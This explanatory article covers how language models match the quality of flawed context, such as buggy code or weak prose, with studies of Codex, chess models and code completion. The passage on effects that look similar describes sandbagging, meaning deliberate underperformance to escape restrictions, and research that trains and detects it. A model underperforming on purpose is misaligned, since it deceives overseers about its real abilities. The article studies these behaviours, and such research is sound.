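# Language models matching the quality of their context instead of doing their best

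## What does it mean for a model to match the quality of its context?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Even on the same task, they tend to produce better work when the text they receive contains careful code or clear prose than when it contains careless code or muddled prose.

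In an early example from the AI company OpenAI, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that a model called Codex got short programming tasks wrong more often after buggy code than after correct code. Each task followed three finished functions (small self-contained pieces of program), which were either all correct or all subtly buggy. One of the buggy functions should list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns an empty list for Earth and Mercury, in that order, because the code only works when the first planet is the one nearer the Sun. After two more buggy functions, the prompt ends with an unrelated task, which is to find the smallest number of elements to change in a list so that it reads the same backwards.

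The planet bug has no obvious counterpart in a function about lists that read the same backwards, so Codex can hardly have copied it. Codex seems instead to have matched the quality of the code in its context.

### Tokens, training and context

A model processes text as tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers can choose other units. Chen and colleagues gave runs of spaces their own tokens because code is full of indentation, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30 per cent. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again, building a whole program or essay one token at a time.

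In next-token prediction, developers run the model over existing text during training and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. This method doesn't separately reward correctness, so if a file in the training data contains a wrong function, the model learns to predict that wrong function.

A model with only this training is a base model, and it does not reliably behave like an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the training text. Post-training later turns a base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for answers that a program can check. Codex had learned by next-token prediction alone, on general text and then on public code, while the chatbots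 and coding agents of 2026 have all had extensive post-training. It is not obvious in advance how much of the 2021 result should still hold after that change.

The context is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, files, examples and earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies. For a coding agent (a model with tools for opening files and running commands), most of the context may be files the agent opened on its own rather than anything the user typed or selected. A demonstration is a question placed in the prompt together with its answer, and a prompt with several demonstrations is called few-shot. The three finished functions in the Codex case are demonstrations as well as code.

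### Quality matching

Quality matching means producing work only as good as the context when the model could do better and the user would want it to. If a small model cannot solve the list task in any context, its failure after buggy code is due to a lack of ability, not quality matching. And if the user wanted a broken function, perhaps as an exercise for students, a broken function is the right answer.

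Quality has several aspects, and a model can match its context in one but not another. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how non-native English affects what users get from language models, found that responses tended to mirror the organisation and vocabulary of the user's prompt but had few grammatical errors, however fluent the prompt was.

Researchers have studied four kinds of flawed context: code with bugs or security holes, wrong demonstrations, weak writing, and mistakes that the user or the model made earlier in the conversation.

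One bad answer is weak evidence that a model is matching the quality of its context, because the same prompt can produce a good answer in one run and a bad one in another. Experiments therefore use many tasks, often with several runs of each, and compare pass rates, the share of answers that pass a set of tests.

### The quality gap and the neutral baseline

The quality gap is a model's score with a good context minus its score with a flawed one on the same tasks. For example, if a model passes 80 per cent of tasks after good code and 50 per cent after flawed code, the gap is 30 points. Some of that gap may exist because the good code raised the score, not because the flawed code lowered it.

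To find out, one needs a neutral baseline: the score on the same task with neither good nor flawed material in the context. Suppose it is 70 per cent. Then

quality gap = (good − neutral) + (neutral − flawed) = (80 − 70) + (70 − 50) = 10 + 20.

With a baseline of 70, the good context adds 10 points and the bad one takes away 20. If the baseline were 52, the gap would still be 30 points, but 28 of them would come from the good context and only 2 from the bad one. Keeping bad code away from the model would help the user most in the first case, while finding good code to show it would help most in the second.

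Context can both raise and lower the quality of a model's work. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a web application in a project that held other applications with security holes, the same applications with the holes fixed, or no other applications. Compared with the empty project, secure applications raised the share of correct and secure results by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4. The average gap between the secure and insecure projects was 7.8 points.

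Individual models differ quite a bit from the average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, 12.5 points, but 9.0 of those came from the help of secure neighbours. GLM 5.3 had a gap less than half that size, about 5.9 points, but 4.5 of those were harm. Judged by harm alone, GLM 5.3 is the model most at risk from bad code, although the gap would suggest GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some tasks don't allow a neutral baseline. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill it in. The task can't be done without reading the surrounding code, so the researchers could only compare a secure version of each project with an insecure one. The gap averaged 35.4 points, but we can't tell how much of it is harm from the insecure code and how much is benefit from the secure code.

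Even where a baseline exists, it is not perfectly neutral. A prompt with nothing added is shorter than one with three functions and gives the model fewer hints about what form of answer the user expects. Careful researchers check whether these differences affect the results.

Studies also subtract different things. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers to a prompt alone with its answers to the same prompt plus added context, such as a wrong solution that the user suggests. The difference measures harm relative to the prompt-only baseline, so it should not be compared directly with a quality gap from another study, which subtracts the result with flawed context from the result with good context.

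### What counts as the model's best

The definition requires that the model "could do better". The usual way to test this is elicitation, which means using prompting or light fine-tuning (a small amount of further training) to get a model to show an ability it already has. In practice, a model's best is the best output anyone can elicit from it on the same task.

A model's answer to a plain question can fall well short of its best. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to get more out of a trained model: encouraging it in the prompt to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a Python interpreter, generating several answers and picking the best, or using a set process to revise a draft. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

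This makes "best" hard to define, since it rises with the effort someone puts in. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each. Given 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 70.2 per cent. Either figure could count as its best. The higher one shows what the model could produce, but finding a correct program among the hundred requires tests that the user may not have.

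To identify quality matching, it is enough to compare a model's performance with what the same model achieves on the same task, with the same number of attempts, in a better context. If a model passes 80 per cent of tasks when the context contains good code, that is enough to show it can, and there is no need to argue about hidden abilities. Its best may be higher. Chen and colleagues judged that even with no examples in the context, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it could, so its performance in a neutral context was not its best either.

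Nam and colleagues describe an everyday example. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and over several turns it keeps offering the same failed fix. The user gives up, opens a new session, and gets a fix that works. The model could fix the bug all along, but the old conversation kept it from doing so.

Good context can raise a model's score by giving it part of the answer. A neighboring secure application, for example, may show the agent the check that its own application needs. The higher score then comes partly from information in the context, so it is less clear that the model could have done as well without it. This affects the Codex design less, because the three functions solve other problems.

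### Effects that look similar

Sometimes the user wants the model to match the quality of its context. A novelist may ask for the next chapter in the voice of a clumsy narrator, and polished prose would be a mistake. Requests to match only some features of the context are harder to judge. In one condition, Sun and colleagues told agents to look at the existing services and "follow the same structure and code style". Programmers often ask for this, and they mean names, layout and conventions. If an agent also copies a security hole, it has matched more than the user asked for, and copying the hole still counts as quality matching.

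Long contexts can lower accuracy even when nothing in them is flawed. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put long stretches of irrelevant text or blank space between the facts of a problem and the question. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, a model restated these facts correctly but concluded that x3 was impossible to determine. When irrelevant text padded the prompts to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 test questions word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 per cent lower than with the short versions.

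Those models are now old, and the effect was uneven even among them. Gemini's score on school mathematics problems went up with blank padding. But experiments still need to control for length. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models as agents by lengthening the description of the environment while keeping the task the same.

The problem is most pressing for earlier mistakes, because a conversation with many mistakes is usually also a long one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of mistakes and length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running sum over many turns, and replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when a history of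 the same length contained more errors, and only this further fall can count as matching.

A model may also score below its ability because it is sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as "the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations". The worry is that a model could escape restrictions by looking less capable than it is. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) trained models to sandbag in order to study how an auditor might bring out the withheld ability.

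Quality matching and sandbagging can look alike, because in both cases the model scores low and the right prompt raises the score. But sandbagging should vary with signs of a test and the consequences of the result, while quality matching should vary with the flaws in the context, whether or not anyone is testing the model.

A low score alone often does not show whether a model is matching its context or deliberately hiding what it knows. *Below-Chance Blindness* starts from a method that psychologists use on people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to a multiple-choice test scores at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models in the study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. The method could also err in the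 other direction, since a model that simply repeats wrong answers from its prompt could score below chance without hiding anything.

Finally, a prompt can be bad because something is missing from it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, which allow more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which pose a clear problem but leave out what is needed to solve it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that underspecified prompts scored 10.9 to 95.3 points lower than complete ones on mathematics, medical questions and coding, and concludes that only the user can supply the missing information. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents, a vague or missing goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 points. Some of those runs stopped because the agent asked for the information it needed, which was arguably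 the best response.

A vague prompt lowers the best answer any model could give without asking for clarification, whereas the flawed contexts that matter here leave that answer available. Real contexts often combine the two problems, since a buggy file may also be the only record of what the program should do. Sun and colleagues dealt with this in their C and C++ tasks by checking that each project still contained the information an agent would need to find and fix the security hole.

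## Why would training on text teach a model to copy quality?

Good and bad work tend to appear in different documents. A programmer who left a bug in one function is more likely than average to leave one in the next, and an essay that opens with muddled sentences rarely becomes clear halfway through. A model learns patterns like these because they help it predict the next token.

### The hidden author

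In next-token prediction, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If half of the files that begin in a certain way later contain a bug, the best prediction is a 50 per cent chance of a bug, even if the model could write the code correctly.

Let q stand for the quality of the author, which the text never states. A good predictor can't observe q, but it can weigh the possibilities:

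P(next | context) = Σ<sub>q</sub> P(next | q, context) × P(q | context).

The first factor describes how an author of quality q would continue the text. The second is the probability that the author has quality q, given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, P(q | context) is proportional to P(context | q) × P(q), where P(q) is the share of authors with quality q in the training data.

Suppose 20 per cent of authors are careless and write bugs into 50 per cent of their functions, while the other authors are careful and write bugs into 10 per cent of theirs. Before any code appears, the odds that an author is careless are 1 to 4. Careless authors write buggy functions five times as often as careful ones, so each buggy function multiplies the odds by five. After three buggy functions, the odds are 125 to 4, which is a probability of about 97 per cent. The predicted bug rate for the next function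 is then 0.97 × 50 + 0.03 × 10, or about 49 per cent. A clean function multiplies the odds by 5/9, because 50 per cent of careless authors' functions are clean, compared with 90 per cent of careful authors' functions.

| Functions already in the file | Chance that the author is careless | Predicted chance of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% |
| One buggy | 56% | 32% |
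| Three buggy | 97% | 49% |
| Three clean | 4% | 12% |

When the software samples from these predictions, the model's code has the predicted bug rate. A model doing its best would stay at 10 per cent or lower in every row, since it can also write code as the careful authors do. Even after three clean functions, the predicted rate is still slightly above that. Chen and colleagues similarly expected Codex to introduce flaws at some rate even after fairly good input.

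Harm from the buggy code accounts for about 31 of the 37 points in this example's quality gap. Most authors are careful, so buggy code is much stronger evidence about the author than clean code is. If 80 per cent of authors were careless, three clean functions would help by about 16 points and three buggy ones would hurt by only 8.

The example is much simpler than real projects, which have many authors, each of whom writes better on some days than others. This makes each flaw weaker evidence about the next function, but some effect remains as long as quality varies more between documents than within them. The equation also describes only a model's predictions. A network could produce the same probabilities without any internal estimate of q, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models form one.

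### Why better predictors may copy more sharply

A model can use a bug as evidence only if it can tell buggy code from clean code. Suppose a weak model classifies functions correctly 60 per cent of the time. It will label as buggy 50 per cent of a careless author's functions and 42 per cent of a careful author's, so the labels tell it little about who wrote the code. After three functions that look buggy, its predicted bug rate rises from 18 to about 22 per cent, while that of a model with perfect judgement rises to 49 per cent. Getting better at spotting bugs should help a model write correct code, but it also lets the model match a bad context more closely. This fits the Codex result, where the shortfall after buggy code grew with model size.

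McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues argued more broadly in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that predicting human text may train models to behave badly on some tasks. They ran a public contest to find tasks on which models get worse as their text prediction improves, and gave prizes to 11. One cause they proposed is that models imitate undesirable patterns in the training data.

Another of their winning tasks showed the opposite trend. The prompt told the model to repeat a sentence containing a small mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually repeated the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it despite the instruction. One typo is weak evidence of a careless writer, and a large model strongly predicts well-formed text. McKenzie and colleagues also report that some of the downward trends in performance reversed in still larger models, so the gap that grew with model size in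 the Codex family may not continue to grow at today's sizes.

### The same inference in worked examples

A similar calculation may explain in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt with no further training. Given a prompt saying that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". According to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021), the model infers a hidden "concept" that the examples share, in this case the usual pattern of a short biography. It learned to do this in training, where it had to infer what kind of document it was processing.

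They proved that this works in a simplified setting where every document follows one concept, θ. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. In the bug example, each buggy function cuts the relative weight of the careful authors by a factor of five, so r is −ln 5.

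The proof requires each example in a prompt to carry more information about the concept than the prompt's unusual format obscures. The format is unusual because real biographies seldom switch from one person to another after a single fact, and this mismatch adds error.

Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning depended on the data having hidden concepts. Larger networks did better in context even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy settings to large language models.

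But a concept in this work is a task or a type of document. The claim that models infer an author's carefulness in the same way goes beyond this work.

### From tasks to authors

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model sometimes partly represents the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written a text, and that this representation shapes what the model writes. He illustrated the idea with a small network trained on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 unlabelled articles. Each article listed ten statements by one author, who believed set A, set B or both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by authors who believed only set A, 89 per cent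 of the statements it generated came from that set.

He also drew on results from real text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong, large models answered truthfully about 38 per cent of the time with a standard prompt. This rose to 58 per cent with a prompt containing truthful answers from a "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The questions in the prompts were unrelated to the test questions, so the models could not copy the answers. However, the helpful prompt also described the professor as careful, which may explain some of the gain.

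Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models group authors whose writing shares features into clusters called personas. If accurate sources also resemble each other in style, a model can recognise the cluster and write accurately even on topics it has never seen a particular source cover.

One test of this used a linear probe on Alpaca, an early assistant model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. From the question alone, the probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with a score of about 65 per cent. That is only slightly better than chance, and the probe may have picked up on false assumptions in the questions.

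Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training Alpaca on truthful answers raised its truthfulness on factually unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not raise it. The model may have improved partly by learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

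In the most informative test, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations by labelled "agents", where every operator had a true and a false meaning. In one dataset, some agents were accurate on nearly all operators and others on almost none. In the other, each agent was accurate on a different few operators. Only models trained on the first dataset reliably extended an agent's accuracy to an operator they had never seen that agent use. Models trained on the second gave false answers for the most accurate agent.

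A model should therefore learn a general notion of carefulness only if careful authors are recognisable as a group across many kinds of work.

### Chess games and player skill

Chess is a good place to look for such a notion because players have numerical ratings, called Elo. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. The records listed the moves but not the players' ratings.

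Karvonen then trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. On the larger model, the probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3 per cent, so the moves alone reveal something about skill, and training added the rest. Leaving out the middle ratings made the task easier. In an earlier attempt to predict exact ratings, the probe was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

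The model played 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300. It won 69.6 per cent of them, counting draws as half. In another 5,000 games that each began with 20 random moves, its win rate dropped to 16.7 per cent. This drop would be expected if the model treated the random moves as evidence of bad players and continued to play badly.

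To test this, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. This gives a "skill vector" that one can add to or subtract from the model's activations during play.

| Win rate of the larger model | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard opening | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

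Adding the vector recovered about half of the performance lost after the random opening. The smaller model's win rate after random moves rose from 15.7 to 31.3 per cent. The drop to 11.9 per cent would be weak evidence by itself, since many kinds of interference make a network play worse. An improvement is much harder to explain as interference. The vector taught the model no chess, so the model must already have had the ability without using it. The vector helped little in standard games, perhaps because the average training game was already above the model's own level.

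Karvonen also ran the probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it labelled 99.4 per cent of them low-skill. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe had only two possible labels and was trained on human games. We also can't attribute the other half of the loss to quality matching. Random moves can leave a position that is strange or already lost, and without a strong player's results from the same positions, we can't tell how well the model could have done.

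*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined what a low skill setting does inside Maia-2, a chess model that receives a player's rating as an input and predicts the move such a player would make, mistakes included. The study used positions where the model blundered at low ratings but found the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threatened piece, averaged about 96 per cent accuracy on the model's activations, with almost no change between novice and expert settings. If the low setting removed knowledge, the probes should have been less accurate there.

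The researchers then retrained only the model's final layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Training that layer on expert-level activations alone still gave 80.0 per cent. They also amplified features linked to the relevant concept, much as Karvonen had added a vector, and this raised the share to 42.7 per cent. Amplifying random features gave only 16.3 per cent, which makes it less likely that just any change to the activations would have the same effect.

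The novice setting changes more of the model's computation than the final choice of move. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off parts of a related model, Maia-3, one at a time. As the rating went up, the choice of move depended more on the later layers, especially for knight forks, where a knight attacks two pieces at once.

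Both Maia models receive the rating directly, whereas Karvonen's model had to infer skill from the moves. None of the three is a general language model, and Jiao and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that general language models use the same mechanism.

There is less evidence from ordinary writing. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to read a writer's language level from the activations of three language models. Probes trained on one collection of learners' essays did not generalize to another. They may have learned the topics or writing habits in one collection instead of proficiency, and a probe for "author quality" could fail in the same way.

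### Copying patterns without inferring quality

A model may match the quality of its context simply by repeating particular patterns it finds there, without estimating the author's skill. If three functions skip the same check, for example, the model may skip it in the fourth. Networks have mechanisms for this kind of copying, including attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy wrong labels from worked examples.

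The two explanations predict the same result for flaws that could recur in the new task, but different results for flaws that couldn't. For example, a mishandled date in one function should make the model write an unrelated sorting function less well if it infers general quality, but should have no effect if it only copies patterns.

The Codex experiment comes close to this test, because the buggy functions solved other problems. But Chen and colleagues chose common kinds of bug, such as off-by-one errors, which can occur in almost any function. Codex may therefore have copied a type of error without estimating anyone's ability. Random chess moves are harder to copy in this sense, and the recovery with a skill vector favours inference. Sun and colleagues' result favours copying, because security holes that could not occur in the requested application changed the security of the agents' code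 only slightly.

A result like that counts against a single, general quality, but q need not be a single number. Programmers who forget to check permissions may be as careful as anyone else with passwords. A good predictor would then infer nothing about password handling from a missing permission check, so its password code would be no worse even if it was inferring quality. The narrower the trait, the more inferring it resembles copying a pattern, and for a trait as narrow as "tends to leave out this check" the two are the same in practice.

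Harm from an irrelevant flaw doesn't settle the question either, because the flaw may disrupt the model just by being unusual. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely for Codex, since its training data contained plenty of poor code. A better control would add equally unusual but correct code and check whether the harm disappears. Models may well do both things at once, because authors who make mistakes also repeat them, and learning either pattern improves prediction.

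### What post-training could change

The derivation applies to a base model. Post-training rewards good answers instead of likely ones, and it moves models away from pure prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human preferences were consistently worse at predicting text than their base models, and that further training on prediction did not fully restore this ability.

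Post-training could change the model's starting assumption about the author. Suppose it lowers the model's initial probability that the author is careless from 20 to 1 per cent. With no code in the context, the predicted bug rate falls from 18 to 10.4 per cent, close to the rate for careful authors. After three buggy functions, it still rises to 32 per cent. The problem would therefore seem fixed in any test whose prompt contains no buggy code.

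A deeper change would be to stop the model's guess about the author from affecting the quality of its output, so that it writes as a careful author would, whatever it has just read. It could still estimate the context's quality, as a tutor or a code reviewer needs to. In the arithmetic experiment of Joshi and colleagues, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the network just before it answered, whichever agent the equation named. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one. If larger models work like this, post-training only has to change the selection, which might explain why truthful fine-tuning worked as well with a quarter of the training questions as with the full set. Chen and colleagues suggested acting earlier, by labelling the training text by quality.

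There is some evidence that post-training changes how models use information more than what information they represent. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed base and post-trained versions of six model families for information about who wrote a text, and concluded that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. If the same holds for quality, a post-trained model would still represent its context as careless, and could go back to matching that quality wherever the new readout fails.

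Whether post-training teaches a model to write carefully regardless of context depends heavily on which contexts it covers. If nearly all of its prompts are clean, a model that always writes carefully and a model that matches its context will give equally good answers and earn the same reward, so training won't favor the careful model.

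## What does buggy code in the prompt do to code completion?

Code was an obvious place to look for quality matching, because a computer can check a finished program by running tests. Between 2021 and early 2025, the main experiments used code completion, in which a model receives the beginning of a file and continues it. More capable models have since superseded all the models in those experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, fixed 54.9 per cent of the bugs in the version of *BuggyMLE* (2026) that plants 50 bugs in a machine-learning project.

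### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues built their test from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems they had written by hand. Each problem has a function description, a correct solution and tests. They used 158 of the problems, and for 30 of them they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug.

Every prompt ended with a description of one of the 158 functions, and Codex had to write that function. The description appeared alone, after three other problems with correct solutions, or after three other problems with buggy solutions. The researchers drew the three problems at random from the 30. In some prompts, they added a comment just before the description telling Codex to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

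They wanted bugs that are common in real code and easy to miss. One function in their sample prompt should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but because of one wrong variable name, it sorts the letters of the whole sentence, once for every word. It still gives the right answer for a single word. Another function in the prompt has a less subtle bug: it uses a name that it never defines, so it crashes on any number above 1.

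The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 1, the software follows the model's probabilities exactly, and at 0.2 it raises the odds between any two tokens to the fifth power, which strongly favours the likelier one. If a bug in the earlier example of careful and careless authors depends on a single choice between two tokens, the predicted bug rate after three clean functions shrinks from 12 per cent to almost nothing, while the rate after three buggy ones only falls from 49 per cent to about 45. A low temperature therefore removes most bugs where the correct code is clearly likelier, but few where the two options are almost equally likely, so it can widen a quality gap.

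Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. This limited effect would be more surprising in a modern assistant, because Codex had not been trained to follow instructions. For a pure predictor, a comment warning of bugs in the previous code may even be evidence that the file has bugs.

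Chen and colleagues published the result as a graph without exact figures, so it is hard to say how large the gap was. Part of the gap came from the correct examples helping, since Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. The expected format can't explain the gap, because the buggy and correct examples both showed it.

They classed the result as misalignment, because Codex could have written better code and the user would have wanted it to.

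### Do larger models copy more?

Chen and colleagues concluded from the growing gap that the problem would probably persist, and perhaps get worse, with more data, larger models and longer training. McKenzie and colleagues later pointed out that larger Codex models still wrote correct code more often after buggy examples than smaller ones did. The gap grew because performance after correct code improved faster with size. They counted the gap as another case of models imitating undesirable patterns in the training data.

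A gap that grows with model size in percentage points is weak evidence that larger models copy more, because larger models start from higher scores. With no examples in the prompt, the smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), solved 2.0 per cent of HumanEval problems in one attempt, and the largest, with 12 billion, solved 28.8 per cent. If buggy code reduced every model's score by a quarter, the smallest model's score would fall by 0.5 points and the largest model's by 7.2, although both would be equally susceptible.

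Larger models would count as more susceptible only if they lost a larger share of their successes. That result would be better evidence that a model that is good at recognising bugs also matches them more closely.

### Bugs in the function being completed

A programmer who asks an editor to finish a half-written function may already have made a mistake in it. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, using two families of small code models, CodeGen and InCoder, both long out of date.

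The buggy-HumanEval dataset contains 1,896 unfinished functions from 107 HumanEval problems. Each is the beginning of a correct solution with one operator changed to its opposite, such as "+" to "−" or "equal" to "not equal". The change makes the full program fail a test, and the code is cut off somewhere after the change for a model to complete. For comparison, the models also completed the same functions without the change, and wrote functions from just the description and first line.

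| Share of completions that passed all tests | Correct partial code | No partial code | Buggy partial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen 2B | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| CodeGen 16B | 68.9% | 20.2% | 4.4% |
| InCoder 1B | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| InCoder 6B | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

For the four smaller models, the pass rate fell from 41.1–54.9 per cent with correct partial code to 0.5–3.1 per cent with buggy partial code. The same models reached 3.9–9.3 per cent with no partial code, so deleting the buggy code would have improved their results.

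Most of the drop comes from losing the help of correct code, rather than from the harm of buggy code. For CodeGen 2B, the gap between the two is 51.8 points. Compared with no partial code, correct code adds 45.6 points and buggy code removes 6.2. Correct code helps this much because it is already part of the solution. Larger models lost more points to buggy code, with CodeGen 16B losing 15.8, but the share they lost did not rise steadily with size. The three CodeGen models lost 85, 67 and 78 per cent, in order of size, of what they scored with no partial code.

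The results were similar for real mistakes. Dinh and colleagues' second dataset has 292 pairs of programs from programming contests. In each pair, the same person submitted a wrong solution and then a correct one, and the first halves of the two programs differed by fewer than 20 characters. The smaller models correctly completed 24.1–37.8 per cent of the halves from correct solutions, but only 1.2–4.3 per cent of those from wrong solutions. With no partial solution, they succeeded 2.9–8.6 per cent of the time.

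In this task, the bug is in the function the model has to complete. The model can only add text at the end, so it can't change the buggy code and has to write something that makes the whole function work anyway. In the Codex task, the buggy functions in the prompt were finished and solved other problems, so Codex only had to ignore them.

A model can sometimes turn buggy code into a correct program. For example, one function should check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It must not compare a number with itself, so the original code makes the comparison only "if the positions differ". The buggy version changes this condition to "if the positions are equal". One model completed it correctly by adding an instruction to skip to the next pair in that case and putting the comparison after the condition.

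The models usually wrote the same completion they would have written without the bug. Dinh and colleagues found that CodeGen 2B's most common completion was the same for the buggy and correct versions of a function in 90 per cent of cases. When they attached the completions written after buggy code to the correct code instead, the pass rate rose from 3.1 to 40.8 per cent, not far below the 54.9 per cent for completions written after correct code.

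So most of what the model wrote was good code attached to a buggy beginning, which is nearly the opposite of quality matching. At most 14 points of the 51.8-point gap could come from the model writing worse code. Some of those 14 may come from completions that correctly worked around the bug and so no longer fit the correct beginning.

The same swap raised the pass rate for the contest programs only from 4.3 to 4.6 per cent, so failing to notice the bug is a weaker explanation for those results. Real corrections often change more than one operator, and a continuation of the buggy version may not fit the corrected one.

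The models may have had enough information to detect the planted bugs. Dinh and colleagues looked for the token whose probability was furthest below that of the most likely alternative. In the function with the threshold, for example, a model might give the wrong operator a probability of 1 per cent and the right one 95 per cent. This method found the line with the bug in about 82 per cent of the altered functions and 53 per cent of the contest programs. Having a model rewrite the suspicious line before completion raised CodeGen 2B's pass rate on buggy functions from 3.1 to 24.9 per cent, but lowered it on correct functions from 54.9 to 49.6 per cent, because the model sometimes rewrote lines that were fine.

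Later models did much better on a related task but still did worse when given faulty code. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) asked models to adapt existing code to a new setting, where parts of it no longer worked. GPT-4o solved 68.7 per cent of the tasks when it wrote the missing code from scratch and 53.2 per cent when it started from the faulty version. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.1 to 53.2 per cent. Both models have since been superseded too, but they were far more capable than CodeGen.

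### Reproducing old bugs

A model can also write a bug when the code before it is fine. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. They gave a model all the code before each faulty line and asked it to continue, then compared its next line with the original bug and the programmers' later fix.

In one case, the code compares two paths, p1 and p2, and needs an iterator (an object that steps through a path's points) for each. The original programmer took the second iterator from p1 by mistake, and GPT-3.5 wrote the same line.

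The study used seven models, all now superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama, Gemma, StarCoder2 and a small CodeGen model. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that were closer to the correction and 149 that were closer to the bug, and the rest resembled neither. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model tested separately, wrote 192 lines closer to the correction and 178 closer to the bug.

Guo and colleagues report that 44.44 per cent of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, but their results for the individual models average about 37 per cent, ranging from 15 per cent for Gemma to 82.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Across all seven models, there were 495 exact reproductions of the correction and 415 of the bug.

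The researchers measured how similar each line was to the two known versions, without running the code. A line could therefore count as buggy because it looked like the bug, even if it worked. Human judges agreed with the automatic labels in 83.7 per cent of the cases they checked.

The even split is also less striking because the bug and its correction are often nearly the same line, and the code before them fits both. A model that could write roughly the right line but could not tell the two versions apart would write something close to each about half the time.

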